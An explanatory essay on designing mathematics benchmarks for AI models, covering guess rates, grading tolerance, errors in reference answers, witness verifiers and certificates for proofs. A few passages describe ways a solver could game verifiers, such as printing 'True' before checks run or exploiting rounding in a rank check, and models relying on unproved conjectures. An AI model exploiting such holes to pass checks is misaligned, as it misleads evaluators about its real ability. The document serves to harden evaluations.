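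The easiest shortcut for a large integer is to work out small cases and extend the pattern. One of Epoch AI's sample problems is to count the points on a certain curve over a finite number system with 5¹⁸ elements. For systems with 5, 25 and 125 elements, a short program gives 6, 26 and 126 points, which suggests that the count is always one more than the number of elements. But the correct count is 5¹⁸ + 6 × 5⁹ + 1. The formula in Epoch AI's solution implies that the pattern fails only when the exponent is a multiple of 6, so a solver who trusted it would have been right if the problem had used 5¹⁷.

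Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, took the same precaution with IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 reworked Olympiad problems. In one problem, they replaced a general *n* with a specific value to make the pattern harder to guess. That probably helps only if the value is too large for the answer to be calculated directly and the small cases don't reveal the rule.

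Numerical experiment is the hardest route to block when the solver can run code. A program that tries triangles on a fine grid will soon find 6.40833 as the maximum in the weighted cosine question, and from there 769/120 is easy to recognise. Asking for more digits helps if they take a lot of computation to get. In the question about primes, a solver could estimate the answer by testing a sample of primes and counting how many have the property. If primes behave roughly like random draws, about 250,000 of them give an error near 0.001, which would be enough if the question asked for three decimals. But the answer needs seven, and an error of one ten-millionth takes about 25 trillion primes, which is too many to test.

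### What grading tolerance does to the guess rate

Physics and engineering answers often involve rounding, so graders accept anything close enough. If a guesser's answer is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a range whose top is *R* times its bottom, and the grader accepts a relative error of up to *τ*, the guess rate is about

ln[(1 + *τ*)/(1 − *τ*)] / ln *R*

| What the guesser knows about the answer | Guess rate at 5% tolerance | At 1% | At 0.1% |
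|---|---|---|---|
| It lies within three powers of ten | 1.4% | 0.29% | 0.03% |
| It lies within one power of ten | 4.3% | 0.87% | 0.09% |
| It lies within a factor of two | 14% | 2.9% | 0.29% |

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a 5% tolerance, but counts a problem that asks for several quantities as solved only if all of them pass. If a problem has two quantities, each with a guess rate of 1.4%, and the guesses are independent, the chance of getting both right falls to 0.02%. Exact matching allows no tolerance, so a solver that knows only the rough size of a count gets no credit for coming close, as *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes.

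Tolerance also lets through answers from wrong methods, which may matter more than blind guesses. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, sets its tolerances by varying the inputs by up to 0.05% and measuring how much the answers change. The resulting tolerances range from 0.2% to 5%. The benchmark then simulates 97 known kinds of mistake to see which the grader rejects. In one type of radiation-dose calibration, leaving out either of two standard correction factors never changed the answer enough for the grader to reject it.

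In the curve problem, the simple pattern gives a wrong answer about three parts in a million below the right one, so even a tolerance of 0.001% would accept it. A grader should require an exact match when the answer is an exact integer. For measured quantities, the designer should check that the tolerance excludes the most likely wrong answers.

### The dispute over FrontierMath scores

In late 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath. Because of this score, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, expected the model to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a former Olympiad silver medallist argued in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the score had misled everybody, including the writer. By then OpenAI was reporting 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, with a Python tool. But when the writer tested the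 public version, it couldn't solve any recent Olympiad problems, and it did worse on competition problems that needed proofs than the writer had in ninth grade.

According to the post, the answer format is to blame. Problems with numerical answers tend to test knowledge of the standard idea and careful calculation, while proofs more often need a new idea. The writer had helped select problems for such contests and found it surprisingly hard to make them creative.

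The gap also arose partly because the writer had been comparing one system's score with another system's proofs. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%, and Glazer replied that the public could not get the higher level of performance out of the model. He had read the reasoning from OpenAI's run, which was far longer and in which the model often caught its own mistakes. A contributor to FrontierMath added that some of its problems were much easier to guess than others, which made any single percentage hard to interpret.

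Epoch AI then asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 of those reasoning records, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) report in *Beyond benchmark scores* that the model solved the problem fully as intended in most of the correct cases. In a substantial minority, it took a shortcut, such as forming a correct conjecture from quick experiments and using it without trying to prove it. This fits the sceptic's account fairly well. A correct many-digit answer rules out a blind guess, but it doesn't show whether the model proved the result it used or relied on a well-supported hunch.

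Results from later in 2025 also showed a gap between answers and proofs. On Luong and colleagues' benchmarks, GPT-5 got 66% of the short answers right but earned only 20% of the points on the advanced proof problems. The two sets contain different problems, so the format explains only part of the gap. An early version of Gemini Deep Think had a much smaller gap, scoring 80% on the short answers and 66% on the advanced proofs.

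By late 2026 FrontierMath had little room left to separate the best models. Its main set, Tiers 1–3, has 295 problems, and Tier 4 has 43 exceptionally difficult ones. In June, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 97.6% for that model on Tier 4, which would be 40 of the 41 unpublished problems.

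OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so some readers will suspect that its models had help. That can't explain Anthropic's model scoring 88%. OpenAI also released new proofs about prime numbers with Astra, including one that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. The objection that models could calculate but not prove is therefore much weaker now, even if it was a reasonable view of o3-mini.

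Scores also rose on other exact-value tests. The best model answered 44 of the Leipzig questions in a single attempt in May 2026 and 91 in September, and only one question remained unsolved across all the trials. Some of that gain came from tools. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 without a code interpreter and 90 with one, though the run with the interpreter also used a higher effort setting. The questions had also been public since June, so later models may have trained on related material. On CritPt, the best score at launch was 5.7%, or 12.6% with tools. A year later, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reported that leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated once experts had regraded the answers.

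### When the reference answer is wrong

Checking an exact value is reliable only if the reference answer is correct. Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate rose for a year and a half. At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error, based on second reviews of a random sample. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

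A correct solver has practically no chance of matching a wrong 12-digit reference answer, so every such error lowers the scores of good models. A large answer space also makes these errors easier to notice, because when several strong models agree on a different 12-digit number, the author should suspect the reference answer. A model that matches a wrong many-digit answer has probably made the same mistake as the author or seen the author's solution.

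The Leipzig organisers used disagreements of this kind to check their answer key. During the later trials they corrected four answers, three of them to the value that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. They also sent the questions that every model had failed back to their authors to recheck. This is sensible, but an error in the key gets less attention when a model happens to give the same wrong answer.

Some disputed marks come from grading errors rather than mistakes by the question writer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* separates faulty questions and reference answers from grader errors, in which a program rejects a correct answer because it's written in a different but equivalent form or uses another convention. Asking for a whole number avoids most of these grader errors, which is one reason to ask for *p*(19) rather than the polynomial itself.

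A question's wording can also contradict its reference answer. For four months, the public sample about primes had a formula that made no sense as written, and apparently nobody reported it until the sceptical post's writer did.

The matrix problem has a subtler error. Its published conditions require matrices *i* and *j* to commute (*AB* = *BA*) unless 3*j* − *i* is a positive multiple of 5. For *i* = 1 and *j* = 2, 3*j* − *i* is 5, so this pair is meant to be exempt. But for *i* = 2 and *j* = 1 it is 1, so the same two matrices must commute. Combined with the other conditions, this makes them equal. The same happens to the other two exempt pairs, so all four matrices are equal and the number of essentially different choices is 1,001. A solver who took the conditions literally would correctly derive 1,001, but the grader would mark it wrong because the expected answer is 625,243,878,951.

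## Asking for an object that a program can check

A witness question has no reference answer that could be wrong, but its verifier can contain mistakes. The designer also has to choose a size at which valid objects are hard to guess.

### From a contest question to a construction problem

The matrix problem in MathConstruct, the benchmark by Balunović and colleagues, is adapted from IMC (2012), a paper from the International Mathematics Competition for University Students. Contestants had to find the smallest possible rank of an *n* × *n* matrix with zeros on the main diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. The answer is 3 for every *n* from 3 upwards, which is easy to guess. In the MathConstruct version, solvers are told the answer is 3 and must produce a matrix with that rank.

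| Part of the problem | In this example |
|---|---|
| Statement | Find an *n* × *n* matrix of rank at most 3 with zeros on the main diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. |
| Parameters | *n*, which a program picks at random from 6 to 15 |
| Verifier | Four checks: *n* rows of *n* entries, zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers off it, rank at most 3 |
| Size limits | *n* must be large enough for the rank condition to matter and small enough for a solver to write the matrix out |
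| Output format | A matrix in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, inside a box |
| Tests of the verifier | Right and wrong matrices whose verdicts the designer already knows |

The solver sees the statement, with a number in place of *n*, and the output format. It doesn't see the verifier.

Putting (*i* − *j*)² in row *i* and column *j* solves the problem at every size. The diagonal entries are zero because *i* equals *j* there, and the others are positive because they are squares of nonzero numbers. The rank condition follows from multiplying out the square:

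(*i* − *j*)² = *i*² − 2*ij* + *j*²

Within one row, *i* is fixed and *j* runs from 1 to *n*. The row is therefore *i*² times (1, 1, …, 1), minus 2*i* times (1, 2, …, *n*), plus (1, 4, …, *n*²). Every row is a combination of the same three rows, so the rank can't exceed 3. When *n* is 4, the matrix is

```
0  1  4  9
1  0  1  4
4  1  0  1
9  4  1  0
```

and the last row equals the first, minus three times the second, plus three times the third.

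### Choosing the size

The 3 × 3 version of the matrix problem is as trivial as the 2 × 2 version, because a matrix with three rows can't have a rank above 3. For *n* ≥ 4, the rank condition amounts to (*n* − 3)² equations on the entries.

| *n* | Entries the solver chooses | Equations from the rank condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 10 | 90 | 49 |

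Even *n* = 4 is a weak test, because a solver can fill in eleven entries at random, solve one linear equation for the twelfth, and start again if the result isn't positive. With 49 equations, that approach is hopeless without some insight into the structure of the matrix, and the question is meant to test for that insight.

Problem size should also have an upper limit, because a solver who knows the method can still make mistakes while writing out a long answer. Balunović and colleagues took ten problems that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking handled reasonably well and tested it on 24 sizes of each. It got nearly all the trivial sizes right, but its accuracy fell as the answers grew longer and the numbers larger. They reviewed by hand any problem whose own solution was longer than 4,000 characters.

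Another way to avoid the length problem is to let the solver submit a rule that generates the object. One problem in ComBench, the Olympiad benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, concerns two cable-car companies on a mountain with 1,089 stations. The witness consists of 1,056 pairs of stations for each company, which would be tedious to write out, but the reference witness is two short lines of code. The first company connects each station *i* to *i* + 1 unless *i* is a multiple of 33, and the second connects each *i* to *i* + 33 as long as that station exists.

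The designer should also check whether a program can find the object by trying possibilities. Balunović and colleagues had models write a brute-force search, gave the program two minutes on one processor core, and changed problems that a trivial search could solve. On the final benchmark, these agents solved under 10% of the problems. Agents that could solve small cases first and generalise from them solved 18.2%, and the researchers kept those problems because they considered spotting the pattern to be real reasoning. That seems fair for a test of whether a model can find a construction, but not for a test of whether it can prove one works. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so anyone reusing these problem sizes today should repeat the check with a current model and more computing time.

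### Testing the verifier

The matrix verifier printed in the paper would reject every correct answer. Its second check requires the diagonal entries to be zero, but its third check rejects any matrix with an entry of zero or less. The third check should cover only the off-diagonal entries. Balunović and colleagues say they tested each verifier on their own solution, which would have exposed the mistake, so they presumably ran a different version.

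A right submission catches a verifier that is too strict. Catching one that is too loose takes wrong submissions, ideally at least one for each condition, breaking that condition and no other. For the matrix problem with *n* = 10, a reasonable set would be:

| Submission | Correct verdict | Fault that a different verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| (*i* − *j*)² | Accept | A check is too strict |
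| The same matrix with every entry multiplied by 7 | Accept | The verifier compares with a stored solution |
| The 9 × 9 version | Reject | No size check |
| 1 everywhere, including the diagonal | Reject | No diagonal check |
| *i* − *j* | Reject | No check for negative entries |
| 0 everywhere | Reject | The verifier accepts zeros off the diagonal |
| 0 on the diagonal, 1 elsewhere | Reject | No rank check |
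| The same, but with 10¹⁸ in place of a single 1 | Reject | The rank check relies on rounded arithmetic |

The last row is more plausible than it looks, because the printed verifier calculates the rank with a standard numerical routine. To allow for rounding, the routine has to treat quantities below some cutoff as zero, and the cutoff depends on the largest entries. The matrix with a single 10¹⁸ has rank 10, but that entry raises the cutoff so far that the routine would treat everything else as zero and return a rank of 1. A solver who stumbled on this could pass at any size without knowing anything about rank. Asking for whole numbers and calculating the rank exactly fixes the problem. This doesn't make the task harder for an honest solver, since (*i* − *j*)² is always a whole number.

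Balunović and colleagues admit that it is hard to cover all the possible wrong solutions. Software engineers have the same difficulty with formal specifications, which state what a correct program must do. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark for verified programs, tests its specifications with both positive and negative cases. Zhang and colleagues automatically run one correct witness through each ComBench verifier. A verifier that accepted everything would pass that test, so human reviewers look for plausible wrong objects that the verifier would accept. They also check whether the requested object still matches the original problem, since a verifier can work as intended and still test for something weaker than the problem requires.

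### Reading the submission

Before a verifier can test an object, a parser has to turn the solver's text into data, and many failures happen at this step. In MathConstruct, one of the most common was writing only the first few entries of a list, followed by "…". Some models wrapped a correct answer in an extra pair of brackets, which the parser was changed to ignore. Models got up to two chances to fix a formatting error, and this improved o3-mini's accuracy by 15%. In ComBench, for 187 of the 400 answers from SU-01, one of the ten models tested, the proof was missing or the grader couldn't score it.

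When Balunović and colleagues also sent o3-mini the verifier's error messages, such as which condition had failed, its score rose from 60.5% to 66.9%. They treat this as an upper bound on what a model could gain by writing its own verifier. For ordinary scoring, feedback should cover only formatting, because telling a solver which condition failed helps it solve the problem.

They also tested the whole pipeline by giving a language model the solution to submit. If the model still fails, the fault usually lies in the instructions, the parser or the verifier.

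Letting solvers submit rules creates a different risk. The cable-car verifier runs the submission as Python code and signals acceptance by printing "True", so a submission could print "True" itself and stop the program before any check took place. It is safer to run the submitted code separately and pass only the resulting data to the verifier. HorizonMath, whose problems mostly have no known solution, requires each construction to be returned as plain data of a prescribed type, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. A language model also inspects the code for forbidden operations.

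### Adapting other kinds of question

Of MathConstruct's 121 problems, 56 ask for any object with certain properties. The rest were originally other kinds of question.

Seventeen came from problems that ask for a proof that infinitely many objects exist. No solver can list infinitely many, but a solver who knows a method for generating them can produce as many as required. The number required has to be too large for a search to find them all. Take the equation *x*² − 2*y*² = 1, which has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers. The first three are (3, 2), (17, 12) and (99, 70), and anyone with a calculator can find them by trial. The fortieth has an *x* of 31 digits, which is far too large to find that way, but a solver who knows that the solution after (*x*, *y*) is (3*x* + 4*y*, 2*x* + 3*y*) can reach it from the first in 39 steps. The verifier must check that the forty solutions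 are all different, or a solver could submit (3, 2) forty times.

Another 18 problems ask for all the objects of some kind. If the complete list is short, the designer can demand all of it, but then someone has to know how many entries it should have, so the problem needs a reference answer again. If the list is infinite, the designer can ask for a fixed number of entries. One Olympiad problem asks for every pair of positive whole numbers such that the cube root of 7*x*² − 13*xy* + 7*y*² equals the distance between *x* and *y* plus 1. MathConstruct asks for 32 pairs with *x* smaller than *y*. The first is (7, 13), where the expression is 343, its cube root is 7, and the distance is 6. OpenAI's o1 worked out a few small cases and noticed that the distances, 6, 12, 20 and 30, were products of consecutive whole numbers. This gave it a formula for generating as many pairs as it needed. It never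 had to show that the formula covers every solution, which the original problem requires.

The remaining 30 ask for a maximum or minimum. The question can give the best value and ask for an object that attains it. Balunović and colleagues do this only when finding the object is a hard part of the problem, because attaining a value doesn't prove that no better one exists.

### The value and the grid

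The 2022 Olympiad problem that Omni-MATH grades by a formula is of this last kind. The solver writes the numbers from 1 to *n*² in the cells of an *n* × *n* grid, one per cell. An uphill path starts at a cell whose number is smaller than all its neighbours' and moves to a larger neighbour at each step. A path can consist of that first cell alone. The smallest possible number of uphill paths in such a grid is 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1.

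When *n* is 4, the formula gives 25. A solver can see where this comes from without building anything: the grid has 24 pairs of neighbouring cells, at least one path ends by stepping across each pair, and the cell containing 1 is a path by itself. That shows there can't be fewer than 25. Whether 25 is possible is a separate matter, and a grid such as this one settles it:

```
 1   9  10  12
 2  15  11  13
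 3   4  14   8
16   5   6   7
```

A verifier can count the paths without tracing each one by going through the numbers in increasing order and working out how many paths end at each. If a cell has no smaller neighbour, its count is 1. Otherwise, its count is the sum of the counts of its smaller neighbours. In this grid, the numbers from 1 to 12 each have a count of 1, 13 has 3, 14 and 15 have 4 each, and 16 has 2, for a total of 25.

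The size of the grid also matters. On a 2 × 2 grid, the minimum is 5, and 16 of the 24 possible fillings attain it, so a random filling would be right two-thirds of the time.

ComBench includes the same Olympiad problem and asks for both a proof and a grid. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 proved that no grid can beat the formula and gave the formula as its answer. For the grid, it said that a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" would work but didn't spell the pattern out. Zhang and colleagues report that the proof scored 6 out of 7 but the verifier rejected the grid part of the answer. A grader that checked only the formula would have given full marks. Ten models made four attempts each, and none of their answers had both a complete proof and a valid grid.

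### Scoring across variations

Because each problem's statement contains symbols, a program can produce several versions of it. Balunović and colleagues read about 3,500 competition problems, picked out 158, kept 121 of those, and made 455 versions from them. They report average accuracy, which gives partial credit for each version solved, and robust accuracy, which counts a problem only if the model solves every version.

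| Model | Average accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 60.5% | 41.3% |
| o1 | 44.9% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.8% |

These results are from early 2025. By that September, GPT-5 averaged 82.0% accuracy, so the benchmark is now more useful as an example for designers than as a measure of current systems.

The gap between the two columns helps show what a single correct object proves. If o3-mini had solved each version independently with a probability of 60.5%, it would have solved every version of only about 15% of the problems. It actually did so for 41.3%, so its successes were clustered, as one would expect if it had a general method for some problems but not others. But about a third of its credit came from problems where it failed at least one version, and it solved roughly one in three versions of those problems.

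Some of those successes may have been recall. One problem is to find sequences that list how many 0s, 1s, 2s and so on they contain. For example, (2, 1, 2, 0, 0) contains two 0s, one 1, two 2s, no 3s and no 4s. These sequences are well known as "self-describing numbers", and o1 recalled them. It solved three of the four versions but failed the one with *n* = 17, although the same construction works for it. Balunović and colleagues suggest that the examples online may use only single digits. Under robust accuracy, o1 gets no marks for this problem, although an average would give it three quarters of them.

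Robust accuracy can also be too harsh, since one arithmetic slip in a long matrix makes the whole problem count as wrong. If a designer reports both figures, readers can see how much the results depend on which one is used.

Both scores are only as reliable as the verifiers behind them. The February 2025 version by Balunović and colleagues had 126 problems, and o3-mini scored 53.8%. They later dropped five problems and corrected the verifiers of five others, and o3-mini's score in the current version is 60.5%. Even if o3-mini had failed all five dropped problems, removing them would have added only about two points, so most of the rise probably comes from valid objects that the earlier version had marked wrong. The conference abstract gives different figures, 127 problems and a best score of 41%, so a quoted MathConstruct result should include the version it comes from.

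### Objects without proofs, and proofs without objects

A model that can build an object may be unable to prove the related theorem, and the reverse also happens. ComBench, from June 2026, measures both abilities on 50 problems. Each model answered every problem four times. A language model graded the proofs at 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and a verifier tested the objects. When Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of the proof grades by hand, they agreed with 45, had minor doubts about four and rejected one.

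The published results include averages for proofs and for witnesses, but not how often one succeeded without the other. Under the scoring rule, if the witness fails, a proof score of 7 drops to 6 and a score of 6 drops to 1, while lower scores stay the same. A failed witness therefore lowers an answer's score by at most five sevenths of the full mark. The rule lowered GPT-5.5's average from 72.3% to 68.4%, so at least 5% of its answers must have had a proof that scored 6 or 7 and a rejected witness. The share can't be above 25%, because 75% of its witnesses were valid.

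Some answers had a valid witness but not a good proof. An answer with both earns at least six sevenths of the full mark. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small model, averaged 22.7% after the rule, so at most 26.5% of its answers can have had both. Since 40.5% of its witnesses were valid, at least 14% of its answers, about a third of those with valid witnesses, had a proof that earned at most one point or that the grader couldn't score.

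| Model | Average proof score | Valid witnesses | Good proof, rejected witness (minimum) | Valid witness, failed proof (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 75.0% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 75.0% | 6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.3% | 75.0% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31.5% | 38.0% | 4% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24.9% | 40.5% | 3% | 14% |

The last two columns are rough minimums, and the true shares could be much higher. A zero means only that the averages don't settle the question. Other evidence suggests that the two abilities differ in the strongest models. On ComBench's 50 other problems, which ask only for a proof, Kimi K2.6 scored 43.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 62.4%, yet the two models produced valid witnesses equally often.

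A proof can be correct even when the verifier rejects the witness submitted with it. On a 2009 problem about covering a chessboard shape with dominoes, GPT-5.5 earned full marks for proving that exactly one arrangement of a certain kind exists. The argument was general and complete, but the verifier rejected the arrangement the model submitted. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Construction-Verification* that when a question asks only for a proof of existence, models often give one without constructing the object. For example, a model asked to show that a function has a lowest point can cite a theorem that guarantees one without calculating where it is.

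Their benchmark for applied mathematics in Lean therefore requires the model to first define the solution using only the quantities in the problem, and then prove that this solution has the required property. This template doesn't guarantee a formula, because Lean still lets a solver define the solution as "a point where the function is lowest, if there is one". A tester who wants a formula has to forbid such definitions as well.

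Kimi K2.6 failed in the opposite way on a 2021 problem, in which a player adds L-shaped groups of three stones to an *n* × *n* board and may clear any full row or column. The task is to find every *n* for which the board can end up empty again, and the answer is the multiples of 3. Kimi submitted a valid sequence of moves for one such board. No sequence of moves can prove that the other sizes are impossible, and Kimi's argument for that part ended in an unsupported claim. The proof earned one point out of seven.

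## Showing that something exists and showing that nothing does

A single example proves that something exists. A claim that nothing of the kind exists, such as Kimi K2.6's claim about the other board sizes, covers every possible case, so no example can prove it.

The earlier question about adding some of the numbers 13, 29, 38, 46, 57, 64, 71 and 92 has the same two sides. Four of the numbers prove that 200 is possible. To prove that 199 is impossible, a solver could list all 256 selections, or save some work by splitting the numbers into two groups of four. The first four numbers can make only these totals:

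0, 13, 29, 38, 42, 46, 51, 59, 67, 75, 80, 84, 88, 97, 113, 126

If 199 were possible, subtracting some total of the other four numbers from 199 would leave a number in the list. The differences are 199, 142, 135, 128, 107, 78, 71, 64, 50, 43, 36 and 7, and none of them is in the list. This evidence is short enough to check by hand, but it grows quickly as more numbers are added. With 40 numbers, each half has more than a million selections to add. A solver could still prove that a total is possible by naming at most 40 numbers.

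### Assignments and refutations

Computer scientists usually study this imbalance through satisfiability. The input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the question is whether some assignment of values meets them all. For example, the conditions "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" are all met when both variables are true, and anyone can check that assignment.

If the list also includes "not x or not y", no assignment works. The first two conditions force x to be true, whatever y is, and the last two force x to be false. A refutation is a list of such steps that ends in a contradiction. A program can check each step, so a refutation is a certificate too, but nothing guarantees that it is short.

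Satisfiability belongs to NP, since a computer can quickly check whether an assignment satisfies the formula. The class co-NP contains the problems for which every "no" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows whether satisfiability also belongs to co-NP, but most researchers expect that it doesn't. If it did, so would every other problem in NP.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for *n* = 7,824 but not for *n* = 7,825. A valid colouring for 7,824 takes up less than a kilobyte, while their proof that none exists for 7,825 took a supercomputer about two days to produce and filled about 200 terabytes.

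The length of a refutation also depends on which steps it may use. Counting shows that eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. But if each step may only combine two conditions, as in the example with x and y, the shortest refutation grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, as Armin Haken proved in 1985. A huge refutation may therefore mean only that nobody has found a shorter argument, or that the proof language can't express it.

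### Impossibility claims with short certificates

Some impossibility claims always have short certificates. For example, every graph that cannot be properly coloured with two colours contains a loop of odd length, which proves that no such colouring exists.

Prime numbers are another example. To say that 8053 is prime is to say that it has no factors except 1 and itself. A Pratt certificate, named after the Vaughan Pratt who retold the story of Cole's blackboard, proves this without trying any factors. The certificate for 8053 consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 8052, which are 2, 3, 11 and 61. The checker raises 2 to the power 8052, divides by 8053 and gets a remainder of 1. It then divides the exponent by each prime factor in turn and repeats the calculation:

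| Exponent | Remainder when that power of 2 is divided by 8053 |
|---|---|
| 8052 | 1 |
| 8052/2 = 4026 | 8052 |
| 8052/3 = 2684 | 3497 |
| 8052/11 = 732 | 2180 |
| 8052/61 = 132 | 6694 |

Since only the first remainder is 1, the powers of 2 pass through 8,052 different remainders before they repeat. None of these remainders shares a factor with 8053, because powers of 2 and 8053 have no factor in common. These are all the possible remainders except zero, so no smaller positive number shares a factor with 8053, and 8053 must be prime. For a larger number, the certificate also has to prove that the listed factors are prime, by the same method. Pratt showed that the certificate stays short, but finding it can be slow, because the solver has to factor *n* − 1.

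Linear programs, which maximise a quantity subject to linear limits, have short certificates as well. Suppose *x* and *y* can't be negative and the task is to maximise *x* + *y* subject to

2*x* + *y* ≤ 10 and *x* + 3*y* ≤ 15

The values *x* = 3 and *y* = 4 meet both limits and give *x* + *y* = 7. Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 5*x* + 5*y* ≤ 35, so *x* + *y* can't exceed 7. The multipliers 2 and 1, divided by 5, are called dual values, and they rule out infinitely many better plans at once.

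As with the uphill paths, a claim about an optimum needs both an object and a bound. In a linear program with an optimum, the value of the best object always equals the best bound, but the two can differ when the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the task is to choose as many points as possible from a graph of four points, all joined to one another, with no two chosen points joined. Each of the six lines allows at most one of its two ends, and adding up these limits shows that the solver can choose at most two points. No other combination of the limits can reduce this bound, because choosing half of every point satisfies all six and gives a total of two. The true maximum is one, and proving it takes a different argument.

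### The Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, solved two famous problems working with the company's AI, Claude. The certificates for the two results are very different.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone nearby. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the map can be undone as a whole, which requires that no two inputs ever give the same output. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions. With *u* = 1 + *xy* and *v* = 4 + 3*xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

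(*u*³*z* + *y*²*uv*, *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²*v*, 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*)

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, *u* and *v* are both −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Expanding the determinant by hand takes longer, but a computer algebra program can do it at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated 20 July, checks the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant unrelated to Lean.

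The counterexample is also very hard to find by luck, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients had to vanish, but a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Brute force was therefore unlikely to work. Mathematicians had long known that a very short counterexample might exist. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* quotes a 2017 remark that a smart undergraduate might write one down. Nobody could have proved the conjecture by writing down a single example, and in two dimensions it is still open.

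The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros off a certain line, apart from a known series of "trivial" ones. One more zero off the line would disprove it, and a computer could confirm that zero. Computers have found trillions of zeros on the line, but this doesn't prove that the rest are there too.

Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Nobody could read that much, but one checking program accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in about 28 minutes on 80. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the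 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled it.

Much of that length was unnecessary. A version with 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 as long, appeared on 25 November, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to checks of both. The size of the first certificate is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence an impossibility claim requires, although even 76,000 lines is much longer than three polynomials and three points.

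### Formal proof as a general certificate

A formal proof can certify either kind of claim, and the same checker works for every question. A verifier written for one problem can usually certify only one kind. For example, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) mentions the search for a Hadamard matrix of a size for which none is known. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can test any matrix a solver submits, but if no such matrix exists, no submission can pass.

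Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid this by stating each open conjecture in Lean and letting the solver prove either the conjecture or its negation. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%. On a random subset of 100, with a budget of $200 each, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%. Most of the 492 conjectures had probably received little attention, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them.

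*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses harder problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models had one attempt at each, with up to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, numbers 74 and 126, and the other four settled none.

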